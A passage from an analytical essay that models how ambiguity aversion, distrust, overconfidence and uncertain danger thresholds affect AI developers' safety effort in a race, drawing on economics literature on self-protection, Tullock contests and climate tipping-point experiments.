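When the danger level is unknown, ambiguity aversion raises developers' safety effort. At η = 5, the average chance of disaster is 19 percent, compared with 26 percent for Bayesian developers. When the productivity of safety work is unknown, aversion lowers safety effort, and the average chance of disaster at the same η is 50 percent, compared with 43 percent for Bayesian developers.

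With two candidate risk functions, greater aversion to ambiguity always shifts weight to the one with the lower chance of survival. This raises effort if that function also has the larger relative slope, meaning that effort brings the two survival probabilities proportionally closer. This is the case when the danger level D is unknown. With no effort, the chance of survival is 82 percent if D = 0.2 and 17 percent if D = 1.8. At an effort of 0.42, the chances are 94 and 60 percent, so effort is partly a way to reduce the ambiguity.

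By contrast, when the productivity of safety work, a, is unknown, effort creates ambiguity. With no effort, the chance of disaster is 63 percent whatever a is. At an effort of 0.36, it is 29 percent if safety work is productive and 57 percent if it isn't. This also explains why effort reaches zero only in the limit as η grows. A developer that makes no effort faces no ambiguity, so it values the first small step towards safety as much as a Bayesian does. Even at η = 50, effort is about 0.04.

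If a could instead be either 3 or 6, the gap between the two survival probabilities widens as effort rises to 0.23, then narrows. Developers' effort is already well above 0.23, so aversion to ambiguity leads them to increase it.

Extreme candidates remain a problem under moderate aversion. Suppose developers give D = 10 a probability of 1 percent and divide the rest equally between 0.2 and 1.8. Effort rises from 0.42 to 0.44 at η = 1 and from 0.45 to 0.52 at η = 2. These may be reasonable responses to a small chance of near-certain disaster. At η = 5, effort rises from 0.50 to 0.71, most of the way to the maxmin figure of 0.81.

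Developers can also have the same beliefs but different attitudes to ambiguity. Suppose a Bayesian races a developer with η = 5. If D could be either 0.2 or 1.8, the Bayesian chooses a safety effort of 0.39, the averse developer chooses 0.49, and the Bayesian wins 54 percent of the time. If a could be either 0.5 or 3, the averse developer is less careful and wins 54 percent of the time. In both cases, the developer whose attitude leads to less safety work wins more often.

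The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on the form of φ. Klibanoff and colleagues show that aversion stays constant when every payoff rises by the same amount only if φ is either linear or the exponential function −exp(−αU)/α. In the exponential case, developers choose exactly as they would under the penalised rule from robust control with a penalty of 1/α, so effort for the unknown danger level is 0.49 at α = 10. Exponential aversion has less effect when there are more developers. At that effort, α = 10 raises the dangerous candidate's weight relative to the mild one about fourfold with two developers, but only by about a third with ten. Each of the ten has a small chance of winning, so its expected payoff is low under both candidates and differs little between them. With constant relative aversion, the number of rivals has no such effect.

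### Three theorems about prevention

Economists use "self-protection" to mean spending that lowers the probability of a loss, such as buying a burglar alarm, and "self-insurance" to mean spending that makes the loss smaller. Safety effort is a kind of self-protection, so theorems about self-protection are the closest published results to the worked model.

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, prove a general rule for smooth preferences, assuming that each additional unit of effort is worth less than the last. The rule compares the candidate risk functions at the effort a Bayesian would choose. Ambiguity aversion raises effort if a little more of it is worth more under the less favourable candidates, and lowers effort if it is worth less under them. The theorems differ because they make different assumptions about the effect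 of effort under each candidate.

Suppose the probability of a loss is either 20 or 40 percent, and some effort lowers the average from 30 percent to 20. The effort might cut both probabilities by a third, to about 13 and 27 percent, which narrows the gap between them, or by 10 points, to 10 and 30 percent, which leaves the gap unchanged.

Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, considered the proportional cut and found that greater ambiguity aversion raises effort. The model has one period and two outcomes, a loss L or no loss. The probability of loss is θp(e), where e is the amount spent and θ is unknown. If w is initial wealth and u(·) is the utility of wealth, the value of a little more effort is

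θK − u′(w − e),

where K is the same for every θ. A Bayesian stops when the average of this expression is zero. The second term is the cost of giving up money, which is always positive, so K must be positive as well. Extra effort is then worth more when θ is higher, which is when the person is worse off, and the general rule gives Snow's result.

Alary and colleagues consider the equal cut and reach the opposite conclusion. Their model also has one period, but it allows several possible levels of final wealth. Ambiguity aversion lowers effort under these conditions:

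- Only the probability of the bad outcome is ambiguous. The relative odds of the other outcomes are known.
- The person's aversion to risk falls as wealth rises.
- Effort lowers the probability of the bad outcome by the same amount under every candidate, or by less under the worse candidates, which widens the gap.
- Wealth in the bad outcome is below the "precautionary equivalent" of the other outcomes, meaning the certain level of wealth at which an extra dollar would be worth as much as it is on average across them.

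With only one good outcome, the last condition just means that the bad outcome leaves the person poorer. With several good outcomes, the bad one can be worse than the others taken together and still lie above their precautionary equivalent. In that case, an equal cut makes ambiguity-averse people exert more effort.

Effort falls because people pay for prevention whether or not the loss occurs. A dollar spent on a burglar alarm hurts most if the burglar gets in anyway, because the owner is then poorer. An ambiguity-averse person acts as if the loss were more likely, so the dollar seems more costly. The benefit doesn't change, since effort lowers the probability of loss by the same amount under every candidate risk function. If a dollar were worth the same to rich and poor people, ambiguity aversion would not change effort in this case.

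Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, has people pay one period before they find out whether the loss occurs. (Berger also co-wrote the study of medical treatment discussed in the previous section.) A person chooses e to maximise

u(w₁ − e) + φ⁻¹(p₁φ(U₁(e)) + p₂φ(U₂(e)) + …),

where w₁ is wealth in the first period and Uᵢ is expected utility in the second. The cost now lies outside φ, so ambiguity aversion affects only the benefit.

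Berger's main condition is decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that −φ″/φ′ falls as expected utility rises. A person who satisfies it makes more effort than a Bayesian if effort narrows the gap between the candidates or leaves it unchanged. If −φ″/φ′ is constant, the person still makes more effort than a Bayesian when effort narrows the gap, but makes the same effort when it leaves the gap unchanged. If effort widens the gap, decreasing aversion does not guarantee more effort than a Bayesian would make.

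Berger regards a widening gap as implausible, because prevention usually reduces both the average risk and the range of possible risks. That seems right for driving lessons but is less convincing for AI safety research, where developers may not know whether the available methods work at all. Two experts who agree on how dangerous an unprotected system is can easily disagree on how dangerous it remains after a year of safety work.

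Courbage and Peter (2021), in *On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions*, find a similar divide using alpha-maxmin preferences. Uncertainty about a vaccine's efficacy or side effects always makes ambiguity-averse people less likely to take it, while uncertainty about the disease can make them more or less likely to do so.

### Why a race changes the results

Safety effort lowers a developer's chance of winning the race, and winning matters only if there is no disaster. The developer's sacrifice is therefore smaller under dangerous candidate risk functions, whereas the homeowner's is larger.

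This reverses the result of Alary and colleagues for an equal cut in risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent under one candidate risk function and 40 percent under the other, and one more step of safety effort lowers either figure by one percentage point. Survival rises from 80 to 81 percent in the first case, a proportional gain of 1.25 percent, and from 60 to 61 percent in the second, a gain of 1.67 percent. The proportional loss in the chance of winning is the same in both. Extra effort is therefore worth more under the worse candidate, so an ambiguity-averse developer makes more effort for any concave φ.

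| What effort does to the candidates' disaster probabilities | One-period insurance model | Two-period model, decreasing aversion | Worked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts each by the same proportion (gap narrows) | More effort | More effort | More effort |
| Cuts each by the same amount (gap unchanged) | Less effort | More effort | More effort |
| Cuts the worse ones by less (gap widens) | Less effort | Either | Either |

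The table compares ambiguity-averse decision makers with Bayesians. The first column assumes a single good outcome and a person who is averse to risk. In the bottom row, a race still produces more effort if the gap widens only slightly, because the proportional gain in survival is what matters. If one step lowered the 20 percent risk by 1.1 points and the 40 percent risk by 1 point, survival would rise by 1.4 and 1.7 percent respectively, and aversion would still favour more care. Aversion leads to less care when safety work may barely help, as in the example where a is 0.5 or 3.

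The linear risk function in many published race models belongs in the top row. If the chance of disaster is d(1 − s), uncertainty about d doesn't change a Bayesian's effort, but it does change the effort of a developer who is averse to ambiguity. When d is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, effort is 0.44 for Bayesians, 0.50 at η = 1 and 0.63 under maxmin. If the unknown is a danger that safety work can't reduce, every candidate risk function has the same relative slope, so aversion doesn't affect effort. Aversion can still keep a developer out of the race because it makes the prize look less valuable.

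Real developers also pay for safety in other ways, and the insurance models may fit those costs better. Money for outside testing is spent before the uncertainty is resolved, as in Berger's model. If the company would survive the disaster, such as a serious accident followed by lawsuits, it would need the money most after the accident, as in the model of Alary and colleagues. The worked model best suits a disaster after which the company's other finances no longer matter.

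### How people respond to ambiguity

Experimenters have found other patterns besides ambiguity aversion, which Machina and Siniscalchi describe as ubiquitous. People commonly avoid ambiguity when they have a good chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss. When a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, many prefer the ambiguous option. Someone with a 10 percent chance of a prize may like the idea that the true chance could be higher, and someone who probably faces a loss may like the idea that the true chance of losing could be lower. However, Courbage and Peter cite evidence that people become more pessimistic under ambiguity in medical decisions, especially about losses of health.

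A race combines several of these situations. In the example with an unknown danger level, a Bayesian developer has a 37 percent chance of winning safely against one rival, and with ten developers each would have less than a 10 percent chance. Developers who think of the race as a long shot at an enormous prize may like ambiguity, in which case the table's figure of 0.27 at η = −1 is a better guide than 0.50 at η = 5. The evidence suggests they would be averse to ambiguity if they thought about a small chance of catastrophe instead. The same people could lean either way depending on how their company presents the decision.

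In the most relevant experiments, reported in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2011), participants could insure against very unlikely losses of large amounts of money. Many refused to pay anything. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer refused, and those willing to pay offered more. But raising the ambiguous probability by a factor of 1,000 hardly changed their offers, which were explained much better by worry than by their own estimates of the probability. These results fit poorly with all the rules in this section, which have developers compare how much safety each unit of effort adds.

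Evidence on self-protection itself is weaker. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996), in *An Experimental investigation of the impact of ambiguity...*, found only slight signs that ambiguity changes how people value self-protection. In a 2021 experiment by Lambregts and colleagues, neither ambiguity aversion nor the kind of ambiguity prudence that Berger's theorem relies on had any effect on self-protection. The theorems may describe a real tendency that is small compared with other influences on people's choices.

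Companies' responses to ambiguity are even harder to predict. In surveys, actuaries and underwriters have wanted higher premiums when the probability of a loss is ambiguous, so professional experience doesn't remove the aversion. But an insurer that sets premiums too low will eventually see the claims, and its managers have to justify the price to colleagues. AI developers get no such feedback about catastrophe. Their founders may also be less averse to ambiguity than most people, since someone who dislikes unknown odds is unlikely to start a company to build a potentially ruinous technology. No published study appears to have measured the ambiguity attitudes of people who decide on safety effort at AI companies, so any value of η for them is a guess.

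### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

If ambiguity aversion is irrational, a developer should try to correct it, and a regulator shouldn't build it into policy. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's first argument that it is irrational is that it leads to absurd behaviour such as avoiding information. This argument, discussed earlier in connection with the maxmin rule, applies less strongly to smooth preferences. A developer with η = 5 that is unsure whether D is 0.2 or 1.8 would give up about 5 percent of its speed to find out, compared with 15 percent for a Bayesian and nothing for a maxmin developer. Learning the true risk function before choosing its effort can never make a developer worse off, but partial information can if the developer expects to respond to it in a way that it now considers unwise.

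Marciano Siniscalchi replied that information is still valuable to people who dislike ambiguity. In his view, they may also want to stick to a plan, and turning down information is one way to do so.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that this literature's "beliefs" are not beliefs in the usual sense, because it has no useful account of how people should update them. Smooth preferences seem to offer one, since a developer can revise the probabilities pᵢ by Bayes' rule. In the repeated race, where D is 0.2 or 1.8 and nothing goes wrong, developers with η = 5 who look only at the current round choose efforts of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47 in successive rounds, while Bayesians choose 0.37, 0.29 and 0.20. The averse developers do learn from each safe round, but they cut their effort much less in response to good luck than Bayesians do.

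A developer that is averse to ambiguity may not keep to a plan that covers several rounds. The weight it gives each candidate risk function depends on how well the whole plan would turn out under that function. Halfway through, only the remaining rounds count, so the weights may be different. The developer may then abandon the plan even though it has learned nothing unexpected, which a Bayesian would never do. A lab that announces a safety policy for its next three systems therefore has reason to check whether it will still agree with the policy when it reaches the third.

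Their third argument is that Ellsberg's bettors misapply a sensible habit. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may have influenced the odds, so people are right to be wary of unknown odds. They stay wary in the laboratory, even though nobody has rigged the urn. This explanation needs no change to the standard theory of choice. The criticism applies less to a cautious AI developer than to the bettors, because much of the evidence about a system's safety comes from teams and companies that want to release it. A developer may be right to distrust this evidence, although a Bayesian would distrust it too.

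Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. Nehring argues that people should aim for robust choices, which perform well across the plausible probabilities, rather than avoid ambiguity for its own sake. Because robustness depends on the available options, a robust chooser can legitimately break the usual consistency rules. The distinction between robustness and ambiguity aversion matters in the race when productivity is unknown. An averse developer cuts its safety effort because the results are uncertain, but an effort of zero is hard to call robust because it does very badly if safety work turns out to be effective.

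In a reply published in the same special issue of Economics and Philosophy (2009) as this exchange, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler question whether it is always rational to satisfy Savage's axioms. They argue that when someone lacks the information to justify a probability, admitting this is more rational than picking one arbitrarily, because rationality involves having reasons for one's beliefs as well as being consistent.

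Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of this in their *Rejoinder* (2009). They credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Truman Bewley with exposing real weaknesses in the Bayesian approach, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. This is the main problem for a developer choosing between a 5 percent and a 50 percent estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Becoming a consistent Bayesian would stop the developer from abandoning its plans without new evidence, but it would still have to decide which estimate to believe.

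## Ambiguity about the prize and about rivals

A developer that understood its technology perfectly would still have to guess how fast its rivals are going and whether their safety work is any good. Economists have studied this kind of ambiguity in contests where people spend money to win a prize, and they find that it makes two evenly matched contestants spend less. Ambiguity may not slow AI races in the same way, because a developer in the worked model gains speed by giving up safety instead of by spending money, and this makes pessimism about rivals a reason to take less care.

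### The standard contest

Tullock's contest works like a raffle. Each of n players spends some amount x on tickets for a prize worth V. A player's chance of winning is its share of the tickets, and it loses what it spent whether it wins or not. If its rivals spend Y in total, one more dollar is worth

V × Y / (x + Y)²

to the player, which is the prize multiplied by the rise in its chance of winning. A player keeps buying tickets until this value falls to one dollar. If all players spend the same amount, Y is (n − 1)x, and each of them spends

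x = (n − 1)V / n².

For a prize of 100, two players spend 25 each and five players spend 16 each.

For any given x, another dollar is worth most when Y equals x, so that the player is level with all its rivals combined. If the player is far ahead or far behind, another dollar is less likely to change who wins.

The worked model has the same rule for winning, with speed in place of spending.

### A prize of unknown value

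Deck, Hathaway and colleagues (2025), in *Contests with Ambiguous Prizes*, study a Tullock contest in which the contestants don't know the odds of the prize being worth more or less. They describe two opposing effects, a direct one from a contestant's own uncertainty about the prize and an indirect one from the ambiguity's influence on the rival.

The standard formula gives a rough idea of the sizes of the direct and indirect effects. Suppose that two players would each spend 25 on a prize known to be worth 100, and that ambiguity makes the prize worth only 80 to one of them. If the rival still spends 25, that player cuts its spending to 19.7. If the rival also dislikes ambiguity and cuts its spending to 20, the contest is close again and the player raises its spending to 20. In this example, the indirect effect (a rise of 0.3) is much smaller than the direct effect (a cut of 5.3).

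Deck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory. They measured each participant's attitudes to risk and ambiguity, then compared behaviour in contests with prizes that were certain, risky or ambiguous. Participants invested significantly more when the prize was risky than when it was certain, but an ambiguous prize significantly reduced investment compared with a risky one.

An ambiguous chance of disaster is much like an ambiguous prize, because a developer that wins gets something valuable only if its AI is safe. The two are most alike when nobody can change that chance and speed costs money. With survival probabilities of 94 or 60 percent, as in the earlier example, a Bayesian would value a prize of 100 at 77, and a developer with an ambiguity aversion of η = 5 would value it at about 69. In a two-player Tullock contest, Bayesians would spend about 19 each and the ambiguity-averse developers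 about 17.

In the worked model, ambiguity about a risk that nobody can change does not affect effort. If safety work changes the risk, a developer partly determines the value of its own prize, which no participant in the experiment could do.

The results may then match or contradict the experiment, depending on what is unknown. In the earlier example with an unknown danger level, risk leads developers to put more into speed and ambiguity aversion leads them to put in less, as in the laboratory. In the example where safety work may barely help, both lead them to put more into speed. To learn about AI races from a contest, an experimenter would have to let participants pay to make the prize safer.

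Newer work in contest theory hasn't taken this approach. In *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026), a manager faces the ambiguity and has to set the prizes without knowing the contestants' cost of effort.

### Rivals with unknown plans

Kelsey and Melkonyan (2018), in *Contests with Ambiguity*, keep the prize certain and make the rivals' spending ambiguous. Their players have neo-additive preferences, which mix a best estimate with the best and worst extremes. A player chooses x to maximise

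V × [(1 − δ) x/(x + Y) + δ(1 − α) x/(x + L) + δα x/(x + H)] − x,

where Y is the player's best estimate of its rivals' total spending, and L and H are the lowest and highest totals it can imagine. As before, δ measures how little the player trusts its estimate and α measures pessimism. The extremes here are levels of competition, not final outcomes, so a player's own spending matters under each of them.

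Kelsey and Melkonyan look for an "equilibrium under ambiguity". In this equilibrium, each player's best estimate, which is correct, is that its rivals will do what is best for them. The player still gives some weight to extremes that its rivals never choose. *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2008) gives a simpler case. A firm considering entering a market would gain 1 if the existing firm accepted it and lose 3 in a price war. The existing firm would accept it, and the newcomer's best estimate is that it will. But a pessimistic newcomer that gives more than 25 percent of the weight to a price war stays out.

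In a contest between two players with the same prize, ambiguity always reduces spending, whether the players are optimists or pessimists. Suppose that the prize is 100, that each player thinks its rival could spend anything from 5 to 100, and that δ is 0.5. By Kelsey and Melkonyan's equation, each player spends 19.3 if both are complete pessimists and 20.4 if both are complete optimists, compared with 25 without ambiguity. Pessimists give weight to the possibility of a rival they couldn't catch, and optimists to the possibility of one they would easily beat. Spending another dollar would gain them little against either rival.

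With more players, optimism can raise spending. In an even contest between five, each player is far behind the other four combined. An optimist imagines that the other four might all spend very little, which would make the contest close and another dollar valuable. With the same prize, range and δ, five mild optimists (α = 0.3) spend 17.3 each and five strong pessimists (α = 0.9) spend 10.2, compared with 16 without ambiguity. Kelsey and Melkonyan find that ambiguity raises spending for 4 to 16 players at α = 0.1, but only for 5 to 9 at α = 0.4. The effect disappears in very large contests because a player would be far behind even if every rival spent the minimum.

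Kelsey and Melkonyan offer this as an explanation for two puzzling results from contest experiments. Participants usually spend well above the standard prediction, sometimes so much that they lose money on average, and the amounts they spend vary widely. Optimism could explain the high spending, and differences in their attitudes to ambiguity could explain the variation. In one of the paper's examples, five players compete for a prize of 50, and the standard prediction is that each spends 8. Players who like ambiguity spend more than that and players who dislike it spend less, however many there are of each kind.

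Ambiguity about rivals is at best a partial explanation, because it can't produce overspending by two players who value the prize equally. Kelsey and Melkonyan point to an experiment by Godoy and colleagues in which pairs of players spent less when they moved at the same time than when one could see the other's choice first. That fits the theory, since a player who can see its rival's choice has little to be unsure about. But most experiments find overspending, which has simpler explanations, such as enjoying winning, spite or mistakes. Bids also depend on how the contest is presented. When Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019), in *That's the ticket*, ran the contest as an ordinary raffle with tickets, participants' first bids were significantly lower than in the usual format, and participants moved faster towards the bids that would earn them the most.

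Kelsey and Melkonyan acknowledge that people facing a new and unfamiliar contest might not reach an equilibrium. They answer that keeping the rest of the standard theory isolates the effect of ambiguity. This is a fair defence of the method, but an AI race may happen only once, which is a reason not to take the exact figures literally.

### When speed costs safety

In a Tullock contest, a pessimistic contestant gives up because losers don't get back the money they spent. In the worked model, however, a developer gains speed by making its AI less safe, which matters only if that AI wins. A developer that expects to lose therefore has little reason to sacrifice speed for safety.

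When the loser's stake b is 0, a little more safety effort reduces a developer's chance of winning by the proportion

(1 − p) / (1 − s),

where p is the chance of winning and s is the developer's safety effort. In an even race between two developers, p is 1/2, which gives the condition used so far. If a developer thinks its rival is faster, p is lower and the proportional loss is larger.

When D = 1 and a = 3, developers who know each other's plans choose a safety effort of 0.42. A developer that plans for the worst case assumes that its rival will put everything into speed and nothing into safety, and chooses 0.37. If both developers plan this way, the chance of disaster rises from 25 to 28 percent, although each makes more safety effort than the other assumes. An optimistic developer, which expects its rival to put only a fifth of its resources into speed, chooses 0.52. In the worked model,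 then, optimism about the rival makes developers more careful and pessimism makes them less careful, whereas both reduce spending in a two-player Tullock contest.

### Distrust

A rival's speed affects a developer's chance of winning, and a rival's safety affects what happens if the developer loses. Developers can't inspect a rival's safety work, so they may be much less sure of it than of their own.

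Let qᵢ be the survival probability if a developer's own AI wins, and let qⱼ be what it believes the survival probability would be if its rival's AI won. The equilibrium condition follows by the same steps as before, except that each win that turns into a loss now replaces an expected payoff of qᵢ with one of bqⱼ:

qᵢ′/qᵢ = (1 − b qⱼ/qᵢ) / (2(1 − s)).

If the developer trusts its rival as much as itself, qⱼ equals qᵢ and the condition is the same as the original. As its trust in the rival falls, the right side grows and the developer makes less effort. Distrust has no effect when b is 0.

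The table gives the equilibrium effort at D = 1 and a = 3 when both developers hold the same view of each other.

| Loser's stake b | Each trusts the other's safety work | Each thinks the other's safety work has no effect | Each thinks the other's AI would certainly cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Suppose the distrust is mistaken and both developers' safety work is equally good. At b = 0.5, believing that the rival's safety work has no effect raises the chance of disaster from 17 percent to between 21 and 22 percent, and believing that the rival's AI would certainly cause a disaster raises it to 25 percent. At b = 0.9, the first belief raises the chance from 8 percent to 19 percent, and the second raises it to 25 percent.

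Distrust does the most damage when developers most fear a disaster. A high b normally makes developers very careful because they have little to gain by being first, but only if they think losing would be safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* found the same tendency in decisions about when to deploy. Here, it also makes each developer less careful before deployment.

A developer with maxmin preferences might think that its rival's safety work is probably as good as its own, but be unable to rule out that the work does nothing. It would then choose the same 0.47 at b = 0.5 as a developer who was sure that the work did nothing. If it gave the two possibilities equal weight, it would choose 0.51.

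If only one developer distrusts the other, it chooses a safety effort of 0.48 and wins 53 percent of the time. The trusting developer cuts its effort from 0.56 to 0.54 because its rival is now faster and less safe. Each developer's expected payoff is 0.62 when both trust each other, but its true expected payoff falls to 0.59 when each mistakenly thinks the other's safety work has no effect. Each developer would therefore gain from being trusted, so one with good safety methods has a selfish reason to show its rival that they work, as long as doing so doesn't also help the rival go faster.

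A pessimistic developer might fear both a fast rival and an unsafe one. If each developer assumes the other makes no safety effort, both choose 0.43 at b = 0.5, close to the 0.42 they would choose if they considered losing the race safely as bad as a disaster.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists call actions strategic complements if each player has more reason to do something when the others do more of it, and strategic substitutes if each has less reason. Safety efforts are complements in the worked model because a more careful rival is slower, which makes speed less urgent, and builds a safer AI, which makes losing less bad.

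Eichberger and Kelsey (2006), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, show that the effect of pessimism about other players depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes. When everyone benefits from others doing more, a pessimistic player gives extra weight to the possibility that the others will do little. It therefore does less if the actions are complements and more if they are substitutes. Both results reverse when players' actions harm each other.

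Donations to a public good are substitutes, since a donor who expects others to give little has more reason to give. In Eichberger and Kelsey (2002), *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, ambiguity raises donations and may reduce free-riding. (The abstract of that paper gives the general rule with the signs the other way round, but the result on donations agrees with the later paper.)

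Whether pessimism about rivals makes an AI race more dangerous therefore depends on whether developers' safety efforts are complements. They are complements if each developer's safety work protects only its own system. But if developers publish safety research that anyone can use, one developer's research can replace another's, and a developer that expects little from its rivals may do more. A company that distrusts a rival could both test its own systems less and spend more on research that makes everyone's systems safer.

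With complements, ambiguity can also determine whether the equilibrium is good or bad. Eichberger and colleagues model two sides in a conflict that each choose how much effort to put into making peace. Peace is worth 1 to each side but requires full effort from both, and anything less brings only small benefits. Suppose full effort lowers a side's payoff by 0.5, and the benefit to each side is only 0.1 when one makes full effort and the other makes none. Without ambiguity, the two stable outcomes are full effort from both sides and no effort from either.

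Suppose both sides are complete pessimists and give more than half the weight to the possibility that the other will do nothing. Then neither makes any effort, even if each one's best estimate is that the other is fully committed to peace. Two complete optimists with equally little confidence in their estimates would make peace, even if each one's best estimate is that the other will do nothing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and pacing are both equilibria in the middle range of hazard for a similar reason, so this kind of pessimism would favour racing there.

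Eichberger and colleagues also find that owners of competing firms can gain by hiring managers more optimistic than themselves, whether the firms compete on quantity (usually a game of substitutes) or on price (usually a game of complements). In the worked model, an owner would gain by appointing a leader who trusts the rival more than the owner does, provided the rival knows about the appointment. That leader would be more careful, and the rival would respond by being slightly more careful too. The gain is small because each developer's effort responds only weakly to the other's.

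### Overconfident contestants

Overconfidence is easy to confuse with optimism about ambiguity. An optimist doubts its estimate and gives extra weight to the good possibilities, whereas an overconfident player has no doubts and is wrong. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, model players who each think that their own spending counts λ times as much as it does, with λ above 1. They know that the others make the same mistake, but not that they make it themselves. In the basic contest, each player spends

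λ(n − 1)V / (λ + n − 1)².

More overconfidence raises spending when λ is below n − 1 and lowers it when λ is above. For a prize of 100, doubling λ from 1 to 2 lowers spending from 25 to 22 with two players and raises it from 16 to 22 with five. The reasoning resembles Kelsey and Melkonyan's, in that overconfidence makes each of two equal players feel safely ahead but makes each player in a larger contest feel closer to its combined rivals.

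With five players, modest overconfidence is enough to push total spending above the value of the prize. This happens once λ exceeds about 1.53, when each player thinks its chance of winning is a little over 27 percent instead of the true 20 percent. Like ambiguity, however, this kind of overconfidence can't explain overspending by two equal players.

The result depends on what players are overconfident about. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris contrast their model with earlier work by Ludwig and colleagues, in which an overconfident player underestimates the cost of effort. Even in a two-player contest, that player spends more and its rational rival spends less. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris argue that political leaders, entrepreneurs and managers usually understand the stakes and the effort required, but mainly misjudge their own chances of winning.

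AI developers could be overconfident about their speed or about their safety, and the worked model gives opposite results for the two. If developers overestimate the effect of their own speed by a factor of λ, the condition when b is 0 becomes

q′(s)/q(s) = (n − 1) / ((λ + n − 1)(1 − s)).

A higher λ always raises safety effort, however many developers there are, because a developer that thinks it is ahead believes it can be careful without losing the race. At D = 1 and a = 3, doubling λ from 1 to 2 raises effort from 0.42 to 0.50 with two developers and from 0.31 to 0.36 with five. But if two developers think D is 0.5 when it is 1, they choose an effort of only 0.26. So a company may take more care if it is convinced that it has the best engineers, but will take less if it is convinced that its systems are harmless.

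Overconfidence about speed has a drawback that these figures don't include. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that it always brings more players into a contest, even when it also makes each player spend more. Additional developers make the race less careful, which can outweigh the benefit of overconfidence. Five developers with λ = 2 choose an effort of 0.36, compared with 0.42 for two developers with accurate beliefs.

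## When the unknown is the location of a danger threshold

In the examples so far, a little more safety effort has usually reduced the risk a little. A risk function can also have a cliff, where disaster is certain if precautions fall short of some level and impossible if they reach it. Economists have studied cliffs mainly because of climate tipping points. They find that people usually avoid a cliff if they know where it is, but often fail to if they don't. This result only partly applies to AI races, where a developer's precautions may protect its own prize more than anyone else's.

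### From coordination to free riding

The economist Scott Barrett set out the main argument in 2013. It applies when precautions add together, as they would if several developers contributed to safety research that all of them use. Suppose there are five developers, a disaster costs each of them 10, and a developer pays 1 for each unit of safety work it does. Together they need exactly 20 units to prevent the disaster.

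If each developer does four units, none gains by changing. Doing one unit less would save a developer 1 but make the disaster certain, for a loss of 10. All five doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one developer acting alone would have to spend 20 to avoid a loss of 10. All five prefer the safe equilibrium, and each will do its part if it expects the others to do theirs, so they only have to coordinate.

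Now suppose they know only that the requirement is between 10 and 30 units, with every value equally likely. Full safety takes 30 units, or six from each developer. But if one developer does one unit less, the chance of disaster rises by only 5 percentage points. Its expected loss from disaster goes up by 0.5, while it saves 1 by doing less work. Every developer has the same reason to cut back, and in the only equilibrium nobody does any work. Each then loses 10, although each would have given up only 6 under full safety. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer acts in its own interest and all of them end up worse off.

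The amount of uncertainty at which cooperation stops being an equilibrium follows from the same comparison. Let X be each developer's loss in a disaster, c the cost of a unit of work and W the width of the range. One unit less saves c and raises the chance of disaster by 1/W, so full safety is an equilibrium only if

X/W ≥ c, which means W ≤ X/c.

In the example, the dividing line is a width of 10, so the developers could still cooperate if they knew the requirement was between 15 and 25. The number of developers doesn't affect this width. A worse disaster raises it, because developers with more to lose can tolerate more uncertainty.

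Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not weaken the incentive to cooperate the way uncertainty about the threshold does. If the requirement is known to be 20 units and the disaster is equally likely to cause a loss of 5 or 15, a developer that does one unit less still saves 1 and loses 10 on average.

### Testing the dividing line

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested both predictions in the laboratory. Uncertainty about the impact of crossing a threshold did not stop people from cooperating, but uncertainty about the threshold's location caused cooperation to collapse.

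Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) ran a sharper test in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by varying the width of the range. They put 500 students into groups of ten, with ten groups for each width. Each player could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and each member lost €15 if the group's total fell short of the threshold. An expensive chip therefore had a net cost of €0.95 to its buyer, so the dividing line was 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

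| Threshold, in chips | Width of range | Outcome for the ten groups | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | Four were certain to avoid it, six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | One had a 7% chance, the others none | 18% |

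Cooperation breaks down where the theory predicts, after only a small change in incentives. When the range of possible thresholds has a width of 10, withholding one expensive chip saves a player €0.95 but costs €1.50 on average. At a width of 20, the average cost falls to €0.75, so the player gains €0.20 per chip withheld, which was enough for cooperation to break down in every group.

The theory is less accurate about how much people contribute once cooperation fails. It predicts that they will contribute nothing, but groups facing a threshold between 100 and 200 bought 77 chips on average. In Barrett and Dannenberg's (2014) *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, groups playing the same game without a threshold bought 49. (That paper's results for the two threshold conditions match those above, so they probably come from the same sessions.) Fear of a threshold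 at an unknown location did make people contribute more. But 77 chips is below the lowest possible threshold, so the average group's extra contributions did nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

### Thresholds with unknown odds

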